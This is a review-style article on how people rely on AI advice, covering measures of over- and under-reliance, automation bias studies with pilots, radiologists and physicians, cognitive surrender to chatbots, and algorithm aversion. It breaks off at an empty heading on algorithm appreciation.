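# Human–AI teams: trust, deference and mutual correction

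## What reliance on AI advice is and how it is measured

Many people now work alongside AI systems on problems that both can attempt, such as reading a scan, spotting a fake review or deciding which patient to treat first. Usually the system gives an answer, and the person may adopt it, move part of the way towards it, or ignore it. Researchers call this response reliance. The study of reliance grew out of older work on how people take advice from each other and how operators use automated machinery. The central difficulty is that the person and the system both make mistakes, so it isn't safe for the person always to follow the AI or always to trust their own judgment.

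Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, examined an elderly woman who had arrived at an emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software had flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the protocol for a sepsis flag was to give intravenous fluid quickly. Scientific American reports that Hart saw a dialysis catheter, which meant that her kidneys were failing and that too much fluid would endanger her. According to Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, he raised this with the supervising nurse, who told him to follow the protocol anyway, and the plan changed only when a nearby physician stepped in.

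There are four ways for such a disagreement to end. Hart was right about the fluids and held his ground. A nurse at UC Davis named Beebe, whose case appears in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, doubted a sepsis alert but went along with it and drew blood from the patient; the test came back negative. Sometimes the software is right and the clinician acts on it. The American Medical Association describes a study of a sepsis alert system called TREWS, in which alerts that clinicians confirmed within three hours went with a median time to the first antibiotic order almost two hours shorter. And if a clinician waves away a true alert, the patient waits. (The TREWS figures leave open how many of those clinicians already suspected sepsis before the alert. That gap matters a good deal for measurement, as will become clear.)

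### Trust, reliance and delegation

Beebe did what the alert prompted, although she did not believe it. She thought that overriding it required a physician's approval and that she could be disciplined if she turned out to be wrong. UC Davis replied that its alert protocols are recommendations. Whether or not she was right about the rules, she relied on the system without trusting it.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour that an observer can see. Lee and See (2004) define trust as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose, a definition the National Academies adopt in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference with the example of a bank customer, who may distrust an adviser but still conclude that following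 the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Self-confidence and workload also affect how much people rely on a system's output. The National Academies point out that it can even be reasonable to rely on a system that does a task worse than its user would, if this frees the user for something more important.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' reports of their own reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations, and found a correlation of 0.425. Self-reports therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, a relationship far too weak for a questionnaire to replace a record of what people did. Part of the mismatch comes from a milder form of Beebe's situation, in which people accept AI advice despite reservations about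 the system. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which this happened.

Delegating a task differs from accepting advice, because a person who delegates sees at most the result, while a person who accepts advice has the case in front of them and could have reached their own view. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed the measures that researchers use, and every definition of appropriate reliance it found assumes that the human receives advice and keeps the final decision. The measures below can't be applied when someone delegates a task unseen, because there is no first answer to compare with the last one. In practice, accepting advice can amount to delegation, as when a nurse carries out every alert without looking at the patient.

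### The judge–advisor design

To find out whether advice changed someone's mind, an experimenter has to know what that person thought beforehand. In the judge–advisor design, which psychologists developed in the 1990s, a participant (the judge) answers a question alone, sees an answer from an advisor, and then gives a final answer. The advisor can be a person or software.

When the answers are numbers, the standard score is the weight of advice:

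weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, sees an AI estimate of 500 km, and settles on 430. They have moved 30 km of the 100 km towards the AI's estimate, so they gave the advice a weight of 0.3. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it fully gives 1. Weights fall outside this range when a person moves away from the advice or overshoots it, but *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), a study of a game show, estimates that this happens in perhaps under 5% of cases. The same study cites an early review that found typical weights of 0.2 to 0.3, and a more recent meta-analysis that found an average of 0.39. Both figures cover advice of all kinds, not AI advice in particular. Averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually reduces error, so 0.5 would be a sensible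 weight for such estimates. Researchers therefore interpret the lower weights as a sign that people overvalue their own opinions.

However, the formula does not include the correct answer, so a weight of 0.9 could mean that the advice brought someone close to that answer or led them far from it. The weight is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero.

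An average weight can also hide differences between people. A mean of 0.4 could describe a group in which everyone moved 40% of the way towards the advice, or one in which four people in ten adopted it fully and the other six ignored it. A designer would want to treat these groups differently. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis presented in 2026, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues question the habit of treating the weight as a single continuous quantity.

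### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

A lot of AI advice is a category and not a number: this review is fake, this patient has influenza. Nobody can move 30% of the way towards "fake". For these tasks Schemmer and colleagues start from the fact that the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. They set aside the four in which the first answer and the advice coincide. The remaining four are the endings of the sepsis cases, and they yield two error rates, each with its own denominator:

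over-reliance = right first answers abandoned for wrong advice / all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

under-reliance = wrong first answers kept despite right advice / all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Schemmer and colleagues report the share of bad advice that people resist and the share of good advice that they accept. Perfect reliance would be 100% on both, which they do not expect anyone to reach. Some AI errors follow a pattern that a person can learn to recognise, but others are random. If all of them were random, the best policy would be to always follow whichever partner is better on average. Judging case by case helps only to the extent that a person can tell some of the errors apart from the correct answers.

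Measures of reliance leave out cases where the person and the AI already agree, because the final answer can't show whether the person relied on the advice. If a radiologist thinks a lump is benign and the software also labels it benign, her report will be the same whether she deferred to the software, checked it carefully or never looked at it. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) exclude these cases for the same reason in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. Agreement may still have an effect, since *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they already like its conclusion, but the answer itself doesn't show this. The TREWS figures have the same problem, since a doctor's confirmation of an alert isn't evidence of reliance if the doctor already suspected sepsis.

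Cases where both the person and the AI are wrong deserve the same care. If a physician would have missed a tumour anyway, the software's matching mistake did not change her answer. Schemmer and colleagues consider this distinction ethically important, and it's hard to disagree, because a system that leads people to abandon right answers poses a different kind of hazard from one that fails to correct their mistakes.

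A drawback of this design is that everyone has to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Hart had no chance to do that, because the flag appeared while he was still listening to the ambulance report. The Manila Bulletin article likewise describes hospital software directing nurses before they have assessed the patient. Forcing people to think first probably makes them less deferential than they would be on a ward where the alert arrives first. Researchers can instead show the advice from the start and use a separate group, working alone, to estimate how many people would have been right without the advice. This is closer to conditions on a ward, but researchers can no longer tell whether any particular person changed their mind.

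### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, a person alone would get 70 right and an AI alone would get 80, but they wouldn't get the same ones wrong.

| First answers | Cases | What the person does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Nothing to resolve | 60 |
| Only the person right | 10 | Yields to the AI in 4 | 6 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | Accepts the correction in 15 | 15 |
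| Neither right | 10 | Both give the same wrong answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 81 |

The team scores 81, which is 70 plus the 15 mistakes repaired minus the 4 right answers lost. With perfect discrimination, meaning that the person accepts every good correction and no bad one, the team would score 90. The last 10 cases cannot be gained because neither the person nor the AI has the right answer.

The team scores one point higher than the AI only because the person accepts good corrections more often (75%) than bad ones (40%). The person switched in 19 of the 30 disagreements. Someone who switched just as often but at random would score about 76 on average, and no fixed rate of random switching could beat the AI's score of 80. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for teams that beat both partners, a result known as complementarity. This team narrowly meets that standard,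 even though the person gave up 40% of their right answers that the AI contradicted.

The final answers match the AI's in 89 of the 100 cases, but 70 of those already matched before the person saw any advice, so the match rate overstates deference.

The choice of denominator does even more damage. Raees and Papangelis describe an older convention that counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, whatever the person thought at first, while the formulas in their own appendix divide by all initial disagreements. Here is the same set of 100 decisions under each method:

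| Method | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cases where that error was possible (Schemmer and colleagues) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| All initial disagreements (appendix of Raees and Papangelis) | 4 of 30 (13%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| All wrong advice and all right advice (older convention) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 5 of 80 (6%) |

This person's behaviour is the same in every row, but they appear to defer too readily in the top row, to be slightly too stubborn in the middle row, and to accept advice without scrutiny in the bottom row. Anyone who compares "over-reliance rates" from two papers without checking the denominators may therefore mistake a difference in calculation for a difference in behaviour.

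The top row best describes a person's tendencies, because it compares what they did with what they had the opportunity to do. However, it doesn't show how many points each tendency loses the team. Stubbornness accounts for 5 of the 9 points between this team and a perfect 90, and over-reliance for 4, even though the rate of over-reliance is higher. This is because the AI was the only correct partner twice as often as the person was, which gave the person more good corrections to refuse.

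### Reading the two rates together

People can become more willing to follow an AI without getting better at spotting its mistakes. They then accept more of its bad advice as well as more of its good advice. When people get better at telling good advice from bad, they accept more of the good advice and reject the bad advice at least as often as before. A single overall score can't distinguish these two changes.

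A study by von Felten and colleagues shows that people's willingness to accept advice can change without any improvement in their ability to tell good advice from bad. In the study, 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with advice from one of two AI models. One model had learned from balanced data and the other from data with too many dengue cases. The researchers picked the cases so that each model was right exactly half the time. With the balanced model, participants accepted 55% of the good corrections and resisted 58% of the bad ones. With the dengue-heavy model, they resisted 75% of the bad corrections but accepted only 12% of the good ones. The most likely explanation, which the researchers favour, is that people noticed the advice was lopsided and stopped following it.

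*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how an overall figure can mislead in the other direction. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the researchers split the trials by whether the AI was right, they found no sign that explanations affected correct and incorrect advice differently. In one split, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The researchers caution against concluding that explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

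The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues is more ambiguous. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with advice from an AI, and half of them also saw the words behind the AI's verdict highlighted. Participants accepted 30% of the good corrections and resisted 72% of the bad ones without highlighting, compared with 39% and 69% with it. Schemmer and colleagues interpret this as a real improvement because the fall in resistance was not statistically significant. They may be right, but the rise in acceptance was at the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.05), and a non-significant fall is weak evidence that resistance did not fall. Average trust in the AI was almost the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so the trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed any effect of highlighting.

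In these experiments, the AI's error rate was also artificial. The hotel-review classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the sixteen reviews so that half of its advice was wrong, as von Felten and colleagues did with their patients. This was reasonable, because with an accurate AI there may be almost no cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong, and the over-reliance rate can't be computed without such cases. But it meant that participants were advised by a system that did no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. How much they resisted it is a poor guide to how much they would resist a system that is nearly always right. Differences between groups within one experiment are safer to generalise than the levels of reliance.

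### What the 2026 review found

Raees and Papangelis searched for peer-reviewed experiments from 2018 onwards that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Of 729 search results, 22 papers qualified. Ten used the older convention, ten used the two rates of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a "dominance" scheme that classifies all eight combinations by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. These approaches differ in their terms as well as their calculations. When a person abandons a wrong answer for correct advice, Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance, but in the dominance scheme it is "beneficial over-reliance".

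The most common measure was the accuracy of the final decision, used in 16 of the 22 papers. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight how often they switched to its answer, but neither measure captures whether agreeing or switching was wise. The search excluded papers that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the wider literature presumably measures reliance less well than these 22 do. The review's appendix also prints the weight-of-advice formula upside down, so a person who ignores the advice gets a division by zero instead of a score of 0.

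Thirteen papers reported over-reliance under that name, and eight reported under-reliance. If researchers look for over-reliance more often than under-reliance, they will find it more often, even if it is no more common.

The evidence is narrow in other ways too. Twenty of the 22 papers used novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online for small paid tasks, and seven simulated the AI. Most tasks had one fixed right answer and most studies looked at isolated interactions, so they reveal little about how people rely on an AI they have worked with for two years, or on a chatbot whose draft is partly right and open to argument. Raees and Papangelis ask for common definitions. Until researchers adopt them, the only way to avoid misreading a study's reliance measure is to check which numerator and denominator it used.

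Research on how people should work with AI systems contains four main views. The first is that people defer too much, letting an automated cue replace their own checking, as experiments on automation bias suggest. The second is that people accept too little correction and keep wrong answers that a more accurate algorithm would have fixed. The third is that the remedy is experience with the system, which calibrates people's trust as they learn where it is reliable and where it fails. The fourth is that each task or case should go to whichever partner is better at it, since combining the two often fails to beat the stronger one alone.

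## The view that people defer too much to machines

On this view, the main danger of working with a machine that is usually right is that people stop checking it. They get its answer before they have looked at the evidence, or while they are busy with something else, and accepting it is easier than testing it. When the machine makes a mistake, nobody catches it. Psychologists call this automation bias and distinguish two errors that come from it. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt despite contradictory evidence, and an omission error is missing a problem because the machine gave no warning. The reliance rates of Schemmer and colleagues can register commission errors but not omission errors, because a machine that gives no alert gives no advice to accept or reject.

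### The cockpit experiments

By the 1990s, computers in airliners navigated, managed fuel and diagnosed faults, and pilots spent much of a flight monitoring them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simplified version of that job. The students had to keep a moving target centred on a screen while watching gauges and responding to abnormal readings. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

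On a few occasions the aid gave no alert when a gauge showed a problem. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. On other occasions the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students took it about two-thirds of the time. The students knew they could catch every one of these mistakes by checking the gauges.

Professional pilots did no better in a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), *Automation Bias*. At one point the cockpit computer displayed an engine fire warning while the engine's other readings stayed normal. Every pilot who received this false alert shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots said they would respond to such a message by reducing the engine's power to idle rather than shutting it down. Many also remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never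 shown. A pilot might reasonably think ignoring a real fire is worse than losing a healthy engine, so the shutdowns are weaker evidence of bias than the students' errors. The false memories are harder to excuse, because pilots who had acted on one cue came away believing they had checked several.

Two pilots together were about as likely to make these errors as one pilot alone. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students who expected to be held accountable for their accuracy made fewer errors. Holding the professional pilots accountable made no measurable difference, although pilots who already felt personally responsible checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

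### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. Some of the explanations they discuss concern motivation. People tend to make decisions in the way that takes the least effort, and following an alert is easier than comparing several gauges. They also believe that machines analyze information better than they do. And they put less effort into a task when they share it with a colleague or a computer, because they feel less responsible for the result.

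Parasuraman and Manzey's own account centres on attention. They argue that automation bias overlaps with complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it seems reliable. Complacency appears mostly when people have several things to do at once. In the student experiment, the moving target needed constant correction, while the gauges already seemed to be monitored. Attending to the target made sense, and seemed more sensible with each uneventful minute. Psychologists call the result "learned carelessness". Parasuraman and Manzey add that an inattentive person may look straight at the gauge that contradicts an alert and fail to take in what it means, which would explain why some people commit the error even after checking.

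Two findings support this account. Complacency falls sharply when a system's reliability varies over time, which gives people a reason to keep watching. Expertise also offers limited protection against complacency. In a 2005 experiment, Metzger and Parasuraman asked experienced air-traffic controllers to detect aircraft on conflicting paths with the help of a device that gave several minutes' warning. When the device failed near the end, far fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they worked without the device.

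None of these explanations fits Beebe's case well, because she doubted the sepsis alert but thought she wasn't free to override it. Changing hospital rules would remedy that kind of deference, whereas the psychological account predicts that people will defer even when they are free not to.

### Radiologists and physicians

Radiologists reading scans have fewer competing tasks than pilots, so there is less reason to expect their attention to wander. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a grade attributed to an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers, who made 12 of the last 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,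 the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced group misgraded more than half of the images with wrong suggestions.

That experiment predates the use of chatbots in medicine, and its participants received the suggestions whether they wanted them or not. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) made consultation voluntary and chose participants who should have been hard to mislead. They were 44 physicians in Pakistan with 20 hours of training in AI literacy, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional references. Half of the physicians saw the recommendations unaltered, while the other half saw a version in which the researchers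 had planted errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted difference was larger for the leading diagnosis, at 18.3 points. Physicians with error-free advice got it right in 90.5% of cases, and those with flawed advice in 76.1%.

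These averages probably understate the effect of the errors in the cases that contained them. The group given flawed advice saw the same good advice as the other group in three of its six cases. If the two groups did equally well on those, the whole unadjusted gap of 11.6 points came from the other three cases, where it would have been about 23 points. Some physicians never saw the errors, because only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors.

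However, neither group worked without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether bad advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Some of the gap between the groups may come from error-free advice helping physicians reach diagnoses they would have missed alone. The mammography experiment also lacked an unaided group. Both experiments show that the quality of the advice strongly affected the quality of the decisions, but that would be true of any advice people use.

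### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven questions that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10. In the first experiment, 359 people answered such questions in a university laboratory; 121 worked alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation.

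People with access to the chat opened it on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with "cognitive offloading", in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking about the result, as when an accountant uses a calculator.

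The 79.8% figure is weaker evidence of excessive deference than it seems. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that people are already inclined to give, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. Many of those who "followed" the faulty chatbot would presumably have made the same mistake without it. The figure is also weak evidence of how hard anyone thought, because Shaw and Nave count every acceptance of a wrong answer as surrender, even if the person checked the reasoning carefully and missed the flaw.

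Accuracy is better evidence. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Because people were assigned to these groups at random, the fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is hard to explain except by the bad advice, which made people miss nearly a third of the questions they would otherwise have got right. The 31.5% average includes the questions on which people never opened the chat.

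By contrast, confidence was higher among people with access to the chatbot, at 77.0 out of 100 against 65.3 for people without it, and it did not fall significantly as they faced more faulty answers. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately, and they were about as confident when the chatbot was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right.

People in these experiments had no second task, so divided attention can't be the whole explanation. Time pressure can't be either. In a second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy generally, but people followed faulty advice at nearly the same rate with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). Trust mattered more. In the first experiment, people who expressed more trust in AI opened the chat more often and followed more of its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on a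 test of reasoning ability followed fewer.

If people defer mainly to save effort, paying them for correct answers should lead them to reject more faulty advice. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty advice they saw, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the good advice. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce surrender.

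The accuracy figures support a more modest conclusion, because payment and feedback also improved the one answer each participant gave without the chatbot.

| Condition | Right without the chatbot | Right with the chatbot set to be wrong | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 28% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 29% |

Motivated people thought harder about everything and so got more right, but bad advice still lowered their accuracy, relative to working alone, by about the same share as it did for less motivated people. The unaided figures depend on a single question per person, so the true shares in the last column could differ by several points. Even so, the table shows no sign that the incentives protected people from the chatbot in particular.

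### The loss of "I don't know"

In all the experiments discussed so far, people had to give an answer or respond to an alarm. Outside the laboratory they can often decline, and a doctor who admits she isn't sure can ask a colleague or order another test. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) examined whether AI advice affects that choice. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Participants could always leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers picked details that seldom appear in text, and the language model that supplied the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time.

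In the first four experiments, participants with access to AI could request its answer to each question. In the last, the answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do above search results. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions that participants declined to answer and, where the researchers report it, the share they got right.

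| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

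Without payment, people with AI advice almost never declined, and they got about a third as many questions right as people without it. In the second experiment, which asked about confidence, people with AI advice rated theirs 75.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

In the unpaid part of the third experiment, people without AI gave wrong answers to about 40% of the questions, and people with AI to about 87%. Of the extra 47 percentage points, 17 replaced right answers and 30 replaced "I don't know". A measure of over-reliance that counts only abandoned right answers would therefore miss most of the additional errors, which came from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know.

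Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people more willing to decline, but that AI advice would weaken this effect. The second half of the prediction failed in all three experiments that tested it. Payment raised the number of refusals by a few points whether or not AI advice was available, although not every increase was statistically significant. It also made people request advice less often (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3 in the third experiment) and answer more accurately when advice was available. (One sentence in the paper says that the accuracy gain came when AI was unavailable, but the paper's own figures show the opposite.)

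Even with these improvements, people's choices about when to answer were far from sensible. With equal rewards and penalties, answering pays only when a person is more likely to be right than wrong. The rates in the third experiment imply an average loss of about half a cent per question for people without AI and about 6 cents for people with it. The researchers infer that AI advice changes people's willingness to use their own judgment but not their capacity to do so. The effect of payment partly supports this, but paid participants with AI still got far fewer questions right than unpaid participants without it, so small payments brought out only part of whatever capacity they had.

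The researchers also argue that deference here can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That follows only if participants could have known it was wrong. Participants never saw the model's name, and when the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same questions, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. A participant used to a leading chatbot therefore had decent reason to expect a correct answer.

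### Whether planted errors prove too much

This problem extends to nearly all of the evidence for the view. The researchers chose or planted the errors, which affected anywhere from 30% of the later mammograms to almost every film question. Real systems are right much more often, which gives people good reason to defer to them. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and its user can't tell its mistakes from its correct answers. Each time the user overrides it, the odds are 19 to 1 that the rejected answer was right. The user does best by always following the system, but an experimenter who planted an error would then record the maximum possible automation bias. Shaw and Nave concede that deferring to a statistically superior system can be optimal.

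Their data strengthen the objection. The participants in their first experiment had some ability to spot errors, since they rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers they saw and only 7.3% of the right ones. If people kept to those rates over 100 consultations with a system that was right 95 times, they would reject about seven right answers and one wrong one. They would finish with at most 89 right, against 95 for someone who accepted everything. At those rates, overriding the system improves results only if it is right less than about 73% of the time. For the participants who received payment and feedback, the threshold rises to about 84%, which is still below the accuracy of many systems that people would want to use.

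Even the deliberately unreliable chatbot, which was wrong about half the time, did no harm on average. In the first experiment, people with access to it got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 45.8% for people working alone, because the good advice helped more than the bad advice hurt. This advantage disappeared only among people who received payment and feedback (63.3% with the chatbot and 64.2% without).

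These experiments can't show that people in general would do better if they deferred less. That depends on how accurate the system is and how well its users can detect its errors, and the experimenters set the system's accuracy artificially.

In several of these experiments, many users could have spotted the machine's mistakes, although the defence of blind deference assumes that they can't. The students in the cockpit simulation had gauges that they knew to be accurate, and students without an aid caught 97% of the events. When people worked alone, nearly half of their answers to Shaw and Nave's questions were right. Because both experiments assigned people at random, they show that people with automated help failed to use information or abilities that similar people used without it. This part of the case for automation bias withstands the objection best, and it doesn't depend on how often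 machines err outside the laboratory. For a trivial task, though, checking often isn't worth the time.

The figure of 95% also gives every error the same weight. A spell-checker and a cockpit fire warning might be wrong equally often, but a false fire warning can lead a crew to shut down a working engine. When a rare mistake would do serious harm, it can be right to check a system that is almost always correct, even if checking wastes some effort and leads to a few needless overrides.

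The results matter most where an institution relies on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Such a reviewer is useful only when the system is wrong, however rarely that happens. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality cautions that human review of AI output works only if reviewers are effective and consistent, which they aren't always. If doctors accepted wrong answers at the rate that Shaw and Nave's participants did, about four out of five errors would reach patients with a doctor's approval. The doctors' confidence would not help identify these errors, because people in that study were about as sure of themselves when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

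Nobody knows whether the real rate is better or worse than that. The planted answers in Shaw and Nave's questions were unusually tempting, and a physician may find an absurd drug dose easier to reject. But under Parasuraman and Manzey's account, people check less as errors become rarer, so a system that fails once in a thousand cases might get less scrutiny than a chatbot that fails every other time. A hospital that relies on a doctor's review as its safeguard would need to know how many errors doctors catch when errors are as frequent as they are in practice. The medical experiments can't show this, because 30% and 50% of their cases contained errors.

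## The view that people accept too little correction from machines

A doctor who reviews an AI system's output can also do harm by overruling it when it is right. On this view, that is the mistake to worry about, because machines already make many judgments more accurately than people do, and people lose accuracy by insisting on their own. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, trace the argument to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed 20 forecasting studies in 1954 and found that statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations better than people did. They also cite a later analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour, in which formulas outperformed people by 10% on average.

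### Why people discount advice

People also give too little weight to advice from other people, so some of their resistance to machine advice isn't specific to machines. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this habit egocentric discounting. One explanation, which Yaniv (2012) discusses, is that people know their own thoughts but not the advisor's, so their own answer seems better supported.

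Caution alone can't explain the habit. Yaniv cites an experiment in which participants gave others' opinions roughly the same total weight whether there were two, four or eight, although eight opinions are much stronger evidence than two. *Receiving other people's advice* adds that advice counts for less the further it lies from a person's first estimate. A large gap can mean that the advisor is badly wrong, but it can also mean that the person is, and then they give less weight to advice that could correct a large error.

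Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form an opinion of an advisor quickly, and that advisors lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. This matters for any system whose mistakes people see.

*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends discounting advice. It accepts that people in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but points out that they also live outside the laboratory, where trusting too readily can go very badly. This defence applies better to advice from a salesman, who may gain by misleading people, than to a weather forecast.

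### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments, with 2,367 people in all, to find out what happens when people see an algorithm fail. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers for a business school. They used facts such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real past applicants had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

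Before the paid task, one group watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the true result each time. A second group made 15 predictions of their own with the same feedback, a third saw both sets of results, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more applicants, earning $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

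People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The same thing happened when participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, a task in which human forecasts had nearly twice the model's error. It also happened when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. Across the experiments, people who had seen the model perform bet on the human most of the time. Seeing a human's mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

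The table shows the average bonus participants would have earned with each forecaster. The maximum was $10 in the admissions task and $1 in the airline task.

| Experiment | Task | Human forecaster | Bonus with the model | Bonus with the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admissions | Participant | $1.78 | $1.38 |
| 2 | Admissions | Participant | $1.77 | $1.09 |
| 3a | Airline passengers | Participant | $0.48 | $0.31 |
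| 3b | Airline passengers | Participant | $0.49 | $0.30 |
| 4 | Admissions | Another person | $1.79 | $1.38 |

People who chose the human therefore gave up about a fifth to two-fifths of their expected bonus. Most people who saw both forecasters had reason to know this, since 83% of them saw the model do better. Dietvorst and colleagues stress that even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform. That was true in three of the four experiments that could test it. In the fourth, experiment 3a, the difference was not statistically significant.

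Some of the lost confidence was justified. In experiment 3b, people in the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, when the true number was 6. People who had seen it perform expected about 15, which was still far too many. They expected only about 9 from themselves, so they still thought the model would do better. Yet even among people who expected more perfect predictions from the model than from themselves, only 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, and only 55% of those who had.

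A possible reason is that participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, so they may have seen human errors as fixable and the model's as permanent. This difference didn't matter in the admissions task, because nobody received feedback during the paid rounds and so nobody could learn from them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

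### Algorithm appreciation

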